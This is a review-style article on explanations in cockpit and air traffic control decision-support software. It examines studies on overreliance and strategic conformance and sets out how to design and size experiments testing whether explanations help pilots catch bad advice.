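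Most of the pilots' difficulties came from symbols. Small green and red arrows showed how important each factor was to the software, similar to a simple feature attribution, but some pilots read them as forecasts. A crew could therefore take an arrow meaning "wind matters a lot here" as a sign that the wind was about to change. Pilots also interpreted red values differently. Some thought red meant that a value was outside the permitted limits, and so might reject a usable airport, while others thought the software merely considered the value bad, and so might keep an unusable one. Short labels such as "over limit" and "within limit, but poor" would probably remove this ambiguity without adding much reading time.

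In one trial, two pilots used the system as a crew, and they seemed to the researchers to make decisions together more effectively. The researchers hadn't planned to study this and treat it as something to test. Djartov and Würfel (2025), in *Navigating Decisions in the Cockpit*, similarly report that pilots appreciated the structure the system gave them, and plan studies with more participants.

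### One line first, detail on request

A *layered* display shows a short conclusion first and lets the pilot open the details. According to Ternus, as of 2024, DLR's system first showed how a malfunction affected the flight and the requirements for the new airport. The next page listed airports with an overall rating and six coloured icons, for distance, runway, wind, weather, visibility and airport operations. Selecting an airport showed the value of every individual factor.

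A crew with a fire on board may only have time for the rating and icons, while a crew with plenty of fuel whose destination airport has closed can open the full list. The design also addresses a complaint from Zhang and colleagues' interviews, where some pilots found seeing everything at once overwhelming.

There is little direct evidence for layering, because none of these studies compared a layered display with one that showed the same information all at once. Ternus came closest, with a version of the system for normal flight that monitors the route and suggests suitable airports. Eighteen pilots used it in an A320 simulator, split into two groups, one of which saw more explanatory details. The pilots rated its usability at 75 out of 100 and were willing to use such a system.

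The additional details made no significant difference to trust, except that in the second session, pilots with more details felt more strongly that they had enough information to trust the system adequately. Ternus used several questionnaires over two sessions, so this difference could be due to chance. Ten independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 40% of the time.

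In the poster *Designing for Appropriate Trust in AI-Based Pilot Assistance*, which may draw on the same experiment, Ternus (2026) suggests that transparency helps pilots assess whether their trust is appropriate. If that claim is based on the questionnaire item, it is too strong, because the item recorded only whether pilots felt they had enough information.

Detail on request also helps only if pilots open it. At NASA's simulated ground station, pilots who saw a success probability opened the weather report or approach chart much less often than those who saw only a recommendation. A favourable first line on a layered display could have the same effect. If the rating is "good" and a note that the weather report is 50 minutes old appears two taps deeper, a busy crew will probably miss the note. A designer could move such warnings to the first line, next to the rating.

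It is well documented that pilots want explanations. All 12 pilots in NASA's slide study, for example, preferred to see reasons. How pilots use explanations in the cockpit is not well documented, but a larger DLR study may at least show how an assistant affects their decisions. In autumn 2025, 21 commercial pilots flew with an assistant called AIR-DA in a cockpit simulator (DLR, 2025). According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, the researchers recorded the pilots' strategic decisions, workload, situation awareness and trust, and were still evaluating the data.

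## What do studies of air traffic controllers and spaceflight operators add?

Researchers have tested explanations on air traffic controllers in ways they haven't yet tried with pilots. In one experiment, every experienced controller preferred the display with the least explanation. Other experiments suggest that controllers accept advice more readily when it resembles what they would have done, which makes it harder to judge an explanation by how often people accept the advice.

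Most of these experiments concern *en-route* controllers, who direct aircraft at cruising altitude. These controllers normally have to keep aircraft at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Two aircraft on course to come closer than that are in *conflict*, and the controller resolves it by telling one or both to turn, climb or descend.

### Three levels of explanation

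In *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, Hurter, Degas and colleagues had 21 people try software that recommends such turns. There were ten experts and eleven students according to the abstract, but eleven experts and ten students according to the participant description. The experts were mostly instructors, and their average age was 41. The students were about to leave training for their first control centre.

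The software uses a *genetic algorithm*. It starts with many possible sets of routes and scores each by how long any conflict lasts, how long the routes are and how many turns the controller would have to order. It keeps mostly the best ones, alters and recombines them, and repeats this many times. The controller then sees the winner in one of three displays:

- The *black box* drew the recommended routes on the radar picture, with the instructions in order and the smallest distance between the aircraft.
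- The *heat map* added green areas where the search had found safe routes and red areas where it had found conflicts.
- The *storyboard* showed the solution step by step, along with a less efficient alternative and what would still work if the controller waited.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the display for 30 to 60 seconds, and drew the solution they would use. They then rated the software on five-point scales.

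| Rating | Significant differences between displays |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Black box above storyboard (p = 0.030) |
| Usability | Black box above storyboard (p = 0.049) |
| Acceptability | Black box above heat map (p = 0.033) and storyboard (p < 0.001) |
| Trust | None |

The explanations did not even raise ratings of understanding, which they should have improved most directly. Asked whether they understood why the software had generated its solution, experts gave an average of 4.0 with the black box, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. Students gave 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. A table in the same paper has slightly different figures, which are possible with 9 or 18 respondents but not with 21, and these also show no benefit from the explanations. Perhaps controllers who can see that two lines no longer cross feel they need no further explanation.

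Hurter and colleagues conclude that explanations are not always necessary. But the name "black box" is misleading, because that display showed where each aircraft would go and how close the aircraft would come to each other. A controller can check most of a solution from that. The experiment therefore suggests that a recommendation shown with its predicted result can be enough, but not that an instruction to turn left would be enough by itself.

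### Experts and students

In interviews after the experiment, all 11 experts said they preferred the black box, mainly because it was easy to understand and let them decide faster. Six of the ten students also preferred it, while three chose the heat map and one chose the storyboard. The experts found the black box significantly more acceptable than the heat map (p = 0.021) or the storyboard (p = 0.002), but the students' acceptability ratings did not differ significantly between the three displays. Students trusted the software more than the experts did (p = 0.009).

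Experienced controllers tended to compare the software's solution with their own and assume theirs was better. Part of the disagreement was about aims, since the algorithm tended to move few aircraft, whereas the controllers said they would sometimes turn several so that no single flight lost too much time. A map of safe and unsafe areas can't resolve that disagreement, because both solutions are safe.

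Students treated the software's solution as equal to their own, and more of them said that a different proposal made them doubt theirs. That doubt is useful if the software is right and harmful if it is wrong. The study reports ratings, interviews and physiological measurements rather than the drawn solutions, which might have shown which group made better decisions.

Some participants liked the heat map because it left them room to find their own route, for example around turbulence that the algorithm didn't know about. The constraint-based display for helicopter pilots had a similar purpose. But the heat map's colours could hide aircraft on the radar picture, and controllers needed more time to read them. Many participants wanted the tools only on demand. They saw more use for detailed explanations in training and planning, although two warned that trainees who used the software too early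 might copy it before developing their own strategies.

The experts may have preferred the black box partly because it looked much like the tools they already used and they had only a short time to learn the other displays.

### Measuring workload from brain signals

Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, report that the heat map reduced mental workload compared with the black box. Their participants match those of Hurter and colleagues in number, sex, age and background, so the paper is apparently a second analysis of the same experiment, leaving out the storyboard.

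Participants wore a headset with eight electrodes that recorded electrical activity in the brain. Two rhythms matter for the workload measure. *Theta* activity at the front of the head tends to rise with mental effort, and *alpha* activity further back tends to fall. The researchers set the frequency ranges for each person from a recording with closed eyes. For someone whose alpha activity peaks at 10 cycles per second, theta covers 4 to 8 and alpha 8 to 12. The index is a ratio:

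workload = frontal theta / parietal alpha

The index was lower with the heat map (F(1, 19) = 5.22, p = 0.034), by a similar amount for experts and students. The effect was modest. Based on the published sums of squares, the display accounts for about 1.6% of the total variation in the index, and differences between individuals account for about 90%. The display accounts for about 22% of the variation within individuals.

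Cartocci and colleagues interpret the lower workload as a sign that the heat map made the recommendation clearer and freed up mental capacity. They may be right, but the index would also fall if participants put less effort into checking the solution. The experiment gave participants one conflict at a time and no other traffic to manage. In the interviews, most controllers expected that checking the explained solutions would take longer and could increase their workload in real operations.

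The researchers also estimated acceptance from the brain signals by subtracting alpha activity at the left front of the head from alpha activity at the right front. A higher value means that the left side is relatively more active, which psychologists associate with being drawn towards something. This value did not differ significantly between the displays (p = 0.070). Even a clear difference would have shown only how controllers reacted to the display, not whether they were right to follow the advice.

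The result for intention to use the software is harder to accept. Cartocci and colleagues report that participants were more willing to use it with the heat map (p = 0.048), based on combined ratings of two statements, one about wanting to use the tool in future and one about liking its interface. Hurter and colleagues combined the same two statements and found that the black box scored higher, with averages of 3.22 against 2.23 for future use and 3.78 against 2.67 for liking the interface. An F test can show that two displays differ, but not which one scored higher. Cartocci and colleagues also report that the experts ultimately favoured the black box. Unless someone can reconcile the two analyses, the claim that heat maps make controllers more willing to use the software is unreliable.

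Participants' ratings of how much the software would improve their work did not differ between the two displays (p = 0.62). Cartocci and colleagues acknowledge that they have no data on speed, accuracy or errors, so their suggestion that heat maps could reduce errors and speed up decisions is untested.

### Controllers' own solutions in disguise

When the experts compare the software's solution with their own, they are judging what researchers call *strategic conformance*, the match between how a person would solve a problem and how the software appears to solve it. The idea is that people accept advice more readily when the match is close. Carl Westin wrote his doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), on this subject.

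The MUFASA project tested this idea on 16 professional controllers. The researchers first recorded how each controller resolved a set of conflicts. Later, the controllers saw similar traffic, with recommended solutions that appeared to come from software. According to Leonardo Times, half of the recommendations replayed the controller's own earlier solutions, and the other half were a colleague's different but workable solutions to the same conflicts. The researchers disguised the replays so that controllers would not recognise them.

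Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than colleagues' solutions. They also agreed with their own more and responded to them faster. The colleagues' solutions worked too, so safety alone is unlikely to account for the difference. Better explanations did not account for it either.

Controllers still rejected their own solutions in about a quarter of cases. They may have judged them more harshly because they thought they came from a machine. Controllers also don't always solve the same conflict in the same way, so they may no longer have preferred the solution they chose in an earlier session.

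### Conformance and explanation in one experiment

Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, varied both the advice and the explanation. They recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed data from 32 of them. Each controller first resolved 36 conflicts without advice. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers received three kinds of advice:

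- *personal* advice, based on the controller's own earlier solutions
- *group* advice, from a model trained on the solutions of many controllers
- *optimised* advice, from software that ignored controllers' preferences and tried to keep the aircraft apart with as little detour as possible

The simplest display showed only the recommended heading. The second added a diagram of the speeds and headings that would cause a conflict. The third also included text that explained the solution and gave the software's target distance between aircraft. Each controller saw all nine combinations of advice and display in two traffic situations.

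The amount of explanation had no significant overall effect on how controllers responded. If anything, they tended to agree less with the advice when it came with more explanation. In one of the Italian situations, the effect depended on the kind of advice (p = 0.011). With more explanation, controllers agreed more with the group advice and less with the personal and optimised advice.

The kind of advice mattered more, but not consistently. In Sweden, controllers agreed more with personal advice than with group advice in one situation (p = 0.003), and more with personal advice than with optimised advice in the other (p < 0.001). In Italy, controllers agreed more with optimised advice than with personal advice in one situation (p = 0.028).

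This result may not count against strategic conformance, because the "personal" advice was often a poor match for the controller's own solutions. Thirty-six conflicts were too few to train a reliable model of each controller, so the researchers based the personal advice on patterns in the recorded solutions. Most controllers had varied in which aircraft they turned and in which direction. In the Italian situation where optimised advice did better, controllers with the plainest display also rated the optimised advice as closer to their own solution than the personal advice (p = 0.005). So they seem to have preferred the advice that looked more like their own solution. This evidence is not conclusive, because controllers rated the similarity after responding to the advice, and someone who likes a solution may be more inclined to call it similar.

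Westin and colleagues think a controller's preferred distance between aircraft was particularly important. The optimised advice aimed for about seven nautical miles in Italy and more than ten in Sweden. They compared controllers whose usual distance was close to that target with those whose usual distance was further from it. In one Italian situation with the fullest explanation, the first group typically left the distance unchanged, while the second typically changed it by about 2.6 nautical miles (p < 0.001).

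The text may have made it easier for controllers to see that the software was aiming for a distance they didn't like. In that case, the explanation helped them even though it made them less likely to accept the advice. Westin and colleagues therefore argue that transparency should help people make an informed decision, which may mean they agree with the software less often. But their analysis covered seven measures, three displays and four traffic situations, or 84 possible comparisons. Eleven were significant, and chance alone would produce about four, so any single result may be due to chance.

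### Why this complicates studies of explanation

An explanation can help some people see that advice suits them and others see that it doesn't. If a study reports only the average acceptance rate, these effects can cancel out. The following numbers are invented:

| Share of advice accepted | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Advice matches the pilot's own view | 80% | 95% |
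| Advice differs from the pilot's own view | 60% | 45% |
| Average if half of the advice matches | 70% | 70% |
| Average if 80% of the advice matches | 76% | 85% |
| Average if 20% of the advice matches | 64% | 55% |

Although the explanation has the same effects throughout, one study would find that it raises acceptance, another that it lowers acceptance, and a third that acceptance doesn't change. The results would differ only because the researchers chose different scenarios.

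The same problem affects the pilot studies. In NASA's slide study, pilots using a particular display could have agreed with the planner more often because its ranking happened to suit them. In the diversion study by Zhang and colleagues, most pilots who accepted the recommendation of Casablanca would probably have chosen it anyway, since almost all the pilots without a recommendation did.

Advice can closely match an operator's own strategy and still be wrong. If NASA's planner had recommended the long runway at Colorado Springs, strategic conformance predicts that the crews who wanted that runway would have accepted the advice readily, even though choosing it led almost all of them to crash.

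### Diagnosing faults in spacecraft

Astronauts far from Earth can't always wait for mission control's help with a fault, because radio signals take too long to arrive. *Anomaly diagnosis* software suggests what has gone wrong. *Effect of Explanations in AI-Assisted Anomaly Treatment for Human Spaceflight Missions* (2022) examined how such software should explain its suggestions on long missions.

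In *Are Explanations Helpful Under Uncertainty?* (Dutta, Josan and colleagues, 2026), participants diagnosed simulated spacecraft faults with the help of a software assistant called Daphne. Each participant completed one session with basic explanations, which described the likelihood of each diagnosis in words, and one with fuller explanations. The researchers studied how uncertainty in the assistant's diagnosis affects people's decisions when the stakes are high and time is short.

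Fuller explanations could be useful when several faults might produce the same symptoms. A likelihood label shows that the software is unsure which fault is present, but an operator needs evidence to choose between them. The closest cockpit parallel is diagnosing icing, where pilots also had to work out which of two problems they faced. Choosing a diversion airport differs because the crew usually knows what has gone wrong and has to decide where to land.

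Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) compare types of explanation more broadly in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human–Autonomy Teaming Task*, published in *Human Factors*. They use a dynamic simulator and evaluate performance, workload, trust, situation awareness and preference. Because they evaluate both performance and preference, their study can show whether people perform best with the explanation they like best, which the ratings from the controller experiments cannot show.

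### What carries over to the cockpit

Controllers and pilots are both licensed and work with safety margins, but their decisions differ in ways that affect how useful an explanation is.

| | En-route controller resolving a conflict | Pilot choosing a diversion airport |
|---|---|---|
| Time available | Usually minutes, with other traffic waiting | A few minutes to half an hour or more |
| Aircraft | Many (up to 22 in the simulated airspace of Westin and colleagues) | One, which the crew also has to fly |
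| Practice | Part of the daily job | A median of 1.5 diversions among the pilots in the study by Zhang and colleagues |
| Changing the decision | Often possible with another turn | Harder as fuel runs down |
| Physical danger | To others | To the pilot as well |

The controllers' complaints about time also apply to a crew with a fire on board, but less so to a crew with plenty of fuel whose destination has closed. The controllers also worried about losing sight of other traffic, and a similar problem can arise with only one aircraft, as it did with the distracting checklist in the experiment by Saunders and colleagues. NASA's simulated ground station is closer to the controllers' situation, because its operators looked after several aircraft at once.

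The difference between expert and student controllers is hard to apply to pilots, because an airline pilot with thousands of flight hours may have an expert's confidence but little more practice at diversions than a student. Pilots may therefore need more explanation than the experienced controllers wanted. Students' ratings are also an unreliable predictor of what pilots will accept, since the student controllers rated almost everything more favourably than the experienced ones did.

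Lack of practice also makes it hard to personalise advice for pilots. If 36 recorded conflicts were too few to model a controller's preferences, one or two diversions are too few to model a pilot's. An airline could collect choices from simulator sessions, but that would risk building the pilot's mistakes into the software.

Pilots might examine advice more carefully because their own lives depend on it, or follow it more readily because they are under stress. Simulator experiments can't show which happens, because nobody in them is in danger.

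The findings on strategic conformance probably apply to pilots better than any finding about a particular display, because they concern how well the advice fits the person's own view. Pilots have shown signs of the same effect. In the diversion study, some changed the software's criteria until it recommended their favourite airport, then took the result as confirmation.

The finding that explanations are not always necessary is harder to transfer to pilots. A controller can see on one picture whether a turn keeps two aircraft far enough apart, and the required distance is a fixed number. A pilot has no single number to show whether Hanover is a good choice, and the most important fact may not be on the screen. A recommended route around a storm is closer to the controller's case, because the pilot can compare it with the weather on a map. But seeing the route may not be enough. In the experiment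 by Layton and colleagues, most pilots given a finished route didn't notice how close it came to the storm.

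## How can one test whether an explanation helps?

An explanation can make pilots accept more good advice, more bad advice, or both, so a useful test has to count the two separately. It also needs far more pilots than researchers have usually recruited. Showing that a display reduces overreliance from 75% to 50% would take about 58 pilots per group, but the Hanover experiment had eight.

### Setting up the comparison

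Suppose an airline wants to know whether its diversion tool should give reasons. It could randomly assign pilots to three groups. The first sees only a table of airports, the second sees the same table with a recommendation, and the third sees the table and the recommendation with reasons. Comparing the second and third groups shows the effect of the reasons, and the first group shows what pilots choose without advice.

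All the pilots have to see the same facts, because otherwise an explanation might help only by mentioning a crosswind that the other pilots couldn't see. Ho and colleagues ensured this in NASA's slide study by including everything the planner used to rate an airport in every display, even the plainest.

A test needs to include some wrong advice, and pilots must be able to notice why it is wrong. If a sensor fails and nothing else in the cockpit reveals it, a pilot who follows the resulting advice hasn't made a mistake. The traffic at Hanover is a fair test because pilots know that other flights also need somewhere to land. Ho and colleagues also gave pilots some information that the planner lacked, but told them to disregard what they already knew about the airports. This kept pilots who knew Denver from having an advantage, but it also discouraged pilots from using their experience, which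 is often how they would catch an omission. Zhang and colleagues encouraged pilots to consider whatever they would in a real flight, which is a better way to test whether an explanation helps.

The participants should be working pilots. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 used novices. Seven used simulated AI. This can be an advantage when testing explanations because researchers can decide exactly which errors the software makes, although the review counts it as a weakness.

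The researchers should record which airport each pilot chose, how long the decision took, which weather reports and charts the pilot opened, and how much the pilot trusted the tool. Trust is worth recording mainly because it may not match the other measures. Kong and colleagues similarly separate measures of the model, the person and the team's performance.

### Deciding what counts as a good choice

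Most diversions have several reasonable answers, so researchers need to settle in advance which airports count as good. Asking a few pilots isn't enough. The four pilots Zhang and colleagues consulted preferred other airports to Casablanca in a group discussion. If the study had marked Casablanca as wrong for that reason, almost every participant would have failed, with or without a recommendation.

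A larger panel would be safer, with each member working alone, without software and with plenty of time. The panel could rate every airport as good, acceptable or poor instead of naming a winner. Advice would count as wrong only if most of the panel rated the recommended airport poor and a better one was within reach. A pilot who picked Leipzig over Berlin would then not be marked down if the panel rated both at least acceptable.

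The panel also has to judge the decision by what the pilot could have known. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) gives the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast, which isn't an error even if the day turns out dry. Similarly, being lucky enough to land at once doesn't justify a crew's decision to fly to a congested airport with little fuel.

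Hullman and colleagues add that participants need enough information to work out the best choice, including how the researchers will score their choices. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions, only ten met this standard. The Hamburg scenario also falls slightly short, because pilots learned which airports the airline preferred only if they asked.

### How much could the explanation help at best?

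Researchers can test whether an explanation helps before they recruit anyone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) distinguishes three values of an explanation: the best result anyone could achieve with it, the part of that result that people don't already achieve on their own, and the improvement when real people use it.

In an invented example, a planner recommends the right airport in 80 of 100 diversions, and the explanation gives the age of the weather report. The report is old in 25 diversions, and the recommendation is wrong in 15 of these. The second airport on the list would be right in 70% of the 25. An ideal pilot would take the second airport when the report is old and follow the planner otherwise. This pilot would be right in 70 of the 75 diversions with a recent report and, on average, in 17.5 of the other 25. The total is 87.5, so the explanation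 could add at most 7.5 right decisions per 100 diversions.

If pilots already look up the age of the report and act on it, the explanation adds nothing. A trial that found no effect would then be only weak evidence about whether the wording or colours work.

### Two rates instead of one

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two rates that separate good reliance from bad. Each participant first decides alone, then sees the advice and decides again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) sets out the definitions case by case. Applied to pilots, they are:

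relative AI reliance = (wrong first choices that the pilot changed to correct advice) / (all wrong first choices followed by correct advice)

relative self-reliance = (right first choices that the pilot kept despite wrong advice) / (all right first choices followed by wrong advice)

Cases where the pilot and the software agreed from the start don't count in such a test. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) points out that this kind of agreement doesn't clearly show reliance.

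The following invented figures cover 100 diversions with each display. When both the pilot and the software are wrong, they have picked the same airport.

| First choice | Advice | Cases | Right in the end, recommendation alone | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 10 | 16 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 0 |
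| Total | | 100 | 78 | 81 |

With the explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 50% (10 of 20) to 80% (16 of 20), while relative self-reliance falls from 80% (8 of 10) to 50% (5 of 10). Agreement with the software rises from 82% to 91%, and the share of good decisions rises from 78% to 81%. Pilots now give up half of their correct choices when the software contradicts them, but readers of a study that reported only agreement and accuracy would conclude that the explanation was a success.

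An explanation's effect on accuracy depends on the mix of cases. If the first two rows had 10 and 20 cases instead of 20 and 10, the same two rates would give 81 good decisions without the explanation and 78 with it. Agreement would still rise by nine percentage points. So an explanation that passed a test on routine weather could do harm in unusual emergencies, where the software is more often wrong and the pilot right. The calculation also counts all errors equally, though an error that adds an hour's drive is much less serious than one that destroys the aircraft.

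The pattern occurs in real data. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), participants who saw explanations based on examples, much like a display of similar past flights, had higher relative AI reliance than those who saw which features mattered (by 0.3 to 32.9%, a 99% confidence interval). They also had lower relative self-reliance than those who saw no explanation (by 1.0 to 24.6%, a 95% interval). The examples apparently made the advice more persuasive whether or not it was right.

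Measuring these rates usually involves asking for a decision before showing the advice, as 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis did. This is a form of cognitive forcing and may itself reduce overreliance, so a tool that shows its recommendation at once could do worse in service than in the test. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing separate groups, but then nobody can tell which pilots would have chosen differently without the recommendation.

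### Reworking the Hanover result

Six of the eight pilots with recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight with the plain table. *Fisher's exact test* measures how easily chance could produce such a gap. It starts from the assumption that the display made no difference and that the same seven pilots would have overlooked the traffic anyway. The p-value is the share of all possible ways to place those seven in the two groups that put at least six of them in the recommendations group:

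p = [C(8,6) × C(8,1) + C(8,7) × C(8,0)] / C(16,7) = (28 × 8 + 8 × 1) / 11,440 = 232 / 11,440 ≈ 0.020

C(8,6) is the number of ways to choose six pilots out of eight. The result matches the published figure. It is *one-sided*, meaning that it includes only outcomes in which recommendations do harm. The researchers expected harm, but recommendations could also have made pilots more careful. Including equally lopsided results in the opposite direction doubles the value to 0.041.

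Zhang and colleagues also compared the other two versions of the tool with the plain table. Running three tests makes a significant result by chance more likely, and they report no correction for this. The simplest correction, multiplying each p-value by the number of tests, raises the one-sided value to 0.061 and the two-sided value to 0.12, both above the usual threshold of 0.05. One could object that recommendations were the main concern and deserved their own test. A published analysis plan that named one main comparison would have resolved this question.

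The result also depends on single pilots and on the definition of overreliance. If one more pilot in the recommendations group had thought of the traffic, the one-sided p-value would have been 0.059 even without a correction. If overreliance meant not giving traffic as a reason to avoid Hanover, three of eight pilots would have failed with the plain table and six of eight with recommendations, and the one-sided p-value would be 0.16. Both definitions are reasonable, so researchers should choose one before they see the data.

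Recommendations may still be harmful. The difference of six against one is large, and it agrees with the experiments on storm routes and helicopters. But the evidence is too weak to justify a design decision by itself.

### How many pilots would be enough?

Suppose that 75% of pilots follow a certain piece of bad advice, as in the Hanover scenario, and that a better explanation would reduce this to 50%. The usual formula for the number of pilots in each of two groups is:

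n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here *p₁* is 0.75, *p₂* is 0.50, and *p̄* is their average, 0.625. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning that four out of five such trials would detect the improvement if it is real. The result is 57.7, so each group needs 58 pilots. Fisher's test is stricter than the approximation behind this formula and would need about 66 per group.

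With eight pilots per group, the chance of detecting the same improvement is only about 9%. Most trials of this size would therefore show no significant effect, even if the explanation saved a quarter of all pilots from a bad decision. The trials that did reach significance would tend to overestimate the benefit, because only a very large difference can be significant with so few pilots.

A test with two groups of 58 would need 116 pilots. Zhang and colleagues paid €150 for a session of about 90 minutes. At that rate, the fees would total €17,400, and the sessions would take about 174 hours. That isn't much for an aircraft manufacturer, but finding the pilots is harder, and Zhang and colleagues relied on participants to recruit others.

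Giving each pilot several pieces of bad advice would reduce the number. Four such scenarios per pilot don't provide four times the information, because a pilot who checks carefully in one will probably do so in the next. If the correlation between a pilot's decisions were 0.3, each group would need about 28 pilots instead of 58:

58 × (1 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 ≈ 28

A pilot who catches the tool's first error will look harder for the second. By the fourth error, the experiment is measuring how pilots treat a tool they know to be unreliable.

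A tool good enough for airline service would be wrong much less often. A more realistic test would give pilots many sound recommendations and then a single bad one. Each pilot would then provide only one informative decision, so the test would again need 58 pilots per group.

Waiting for real errors takes even longer. Suppose an airline has 500 diversions a year, its tool is wrong in 5% of them, and the pilot's own first choice would have been right in half of those. That leaves 12 or 13 informative cases a year, so collecting 116 would take more than nine years. The airline also wouldn't know what its pilots had in mind before they saw the recommendation.

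### Experiments outside aviation

Researchers have run much larger experiments on other tasks, mostly with people who weren't experts. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) concluded from the results up to then that explanations rarely led to appropriate reliance and sometimes made reliance less appropriate.

A year later, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (*Hedges' g*), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference.

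What mattered was who knew more. In one set of experiments included in the analysis, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the software. If so, pilots should benefit more from checking advice about traffic than advice about headwinds, which several pilots in the older flight planning experiment overlooked. This is another reason to test an explanation on several kinds of error.

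Later evidence is more mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). This time, however, the gain over people alone was larger when the AI gave explanations (p = 0.002).

This finding doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. When an AI is better than its users, an explanation that persuades them to follow the AI blindly also improves their results. The analysis compared different experiments, so other features of the studies with explanations might account for the gain. It also excluded rule-based aids like the scoring software in the Hamburg scenario.

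### Explanations that persuade

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, separated persuasion from error detection in an experiment where 240 people judged the prices of used cars. The AI's advice combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on the car's specifications. Some participants saw only the combined advice, while others also saw the two assessments. Half of each group received explanations in words.

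The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether its two assessments agreed or conflicted. Agreement was no sign that the advice was correct, but participants who saw the assessments agree still followed the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing them conflict didn't change their decisions. The explanations in words improved accuracy, but they too worked by making people follow the AI more, which is enough to improve accuracy when the AI is right 75% of the time.

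A row of blue ratings on a diversion display could have the same effect. Pilots may take "Excellent" for the route, the approach and the runway as three independent assessments, even though one planner produced them all and may have based them on the same outdated weather report.

*Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports that earlier studies also found that people tend to believe long, plausible explanations without examining their logic. The paper proposes showing supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low, to try to reduce underreliance without increasing overreliance as much.

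### Explanations that make checking cheap

Other explanations have reduced overreliance under certain conditions. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Vasconcelos and colleagues that found this, but question how often real tasks meet those conditions. The main idea is that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Solving a large maze takes a while, but if the software draws its proposed path, anyone can quickly see whether it runs through a wall. Raees and Papangelis add that the stakes matter too, since people check more carefully before sending an email to their boss than when judging the mood of a tweet.

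*In Search of Verifiability* likewise argues that an explanation helps to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. "Needs 2,100 metres, 2,400 available" passes this test, unlike "Best overall balance of factors", because a pilot can compare the second number with the airport chart in seconds. However, it makes only that one check easier.

Causal explanations may have an advantage here. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which they helped people recognise when an AI was wrong. Misleading pictures were often more persuasive than errors in text, but people questioned the AI more when the picture and the text contradicted each other. Mishra and colleagues mention another experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less specifically on incorrect answers. So a visible flaw in the reasoning can be useful. None of this work involved pilots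 choosing airports.

A test should also record separately whether pilots read the explanation and whether they opened the underlying facts. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the evidence behind an AI's advice reported relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations reported relying on it more. It is unclear whether using these materials changed how much people relied on the AI or the other way around. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed", which suggests that distrust led to checking.

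### First use and later use

Most experiments observe people who are new to the software. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. The typical study had one session with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on whether the answers were right. Only ten papers included feedback.

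When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive, but its interval included zero (g = 0.30, −0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues conclude that explanations help mainly when people can learn how reliable the AI is. The evidence is indirect because no study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not.

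If they are right, a single simulator session may underestimate how much an explanation can help. A pilot who learns in training that the software ignores traffic could use the list of criteria much better next time. Years of use could also make explanations less helpful, since a pilot who has read a hundred sound ones may stop reading them.

Real diversions teach pilots little about how another choice would have turned out. A crew that diverts to Hanover finds out about the queue there, but not how things would have gone in Berlin. Simulator training could show them by replaying the diversion with a different choice. To test whether this feedback helps, an airline could give it to half of its pilots, bring everyone back after six months and compare how often each group catches an error. The error would have to differ from those used in training, or the test would only measure whether pilots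 remember them.

### When pilots have to say what they are thinking

Both the Hanover experiment and NASA's slide study asked pilots to think aloud. This can reveal why a pilot chose an airport, but it can also change the choice. Psychologists generally find that voicing thoughts mostly slows people down, while having to justify them can improve performance. Zhang and colleagues asked pilots to voice their thoughts; Ho and colleagues also asked them to explain their decisions, with a researcher in the room taking notes. A pilot who has to give reasons for choosing Hanover may consider the traffic, which they might not have done in a quiet cockpit.

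The effect of thinking aloud could also differ between displays. A pilot who sees a list of reasons can read them out, while a pilot who sees only a recommendation has to come up with their own. Thinking aloud might then help the second pilot more and make the explanation look less useful than it is.

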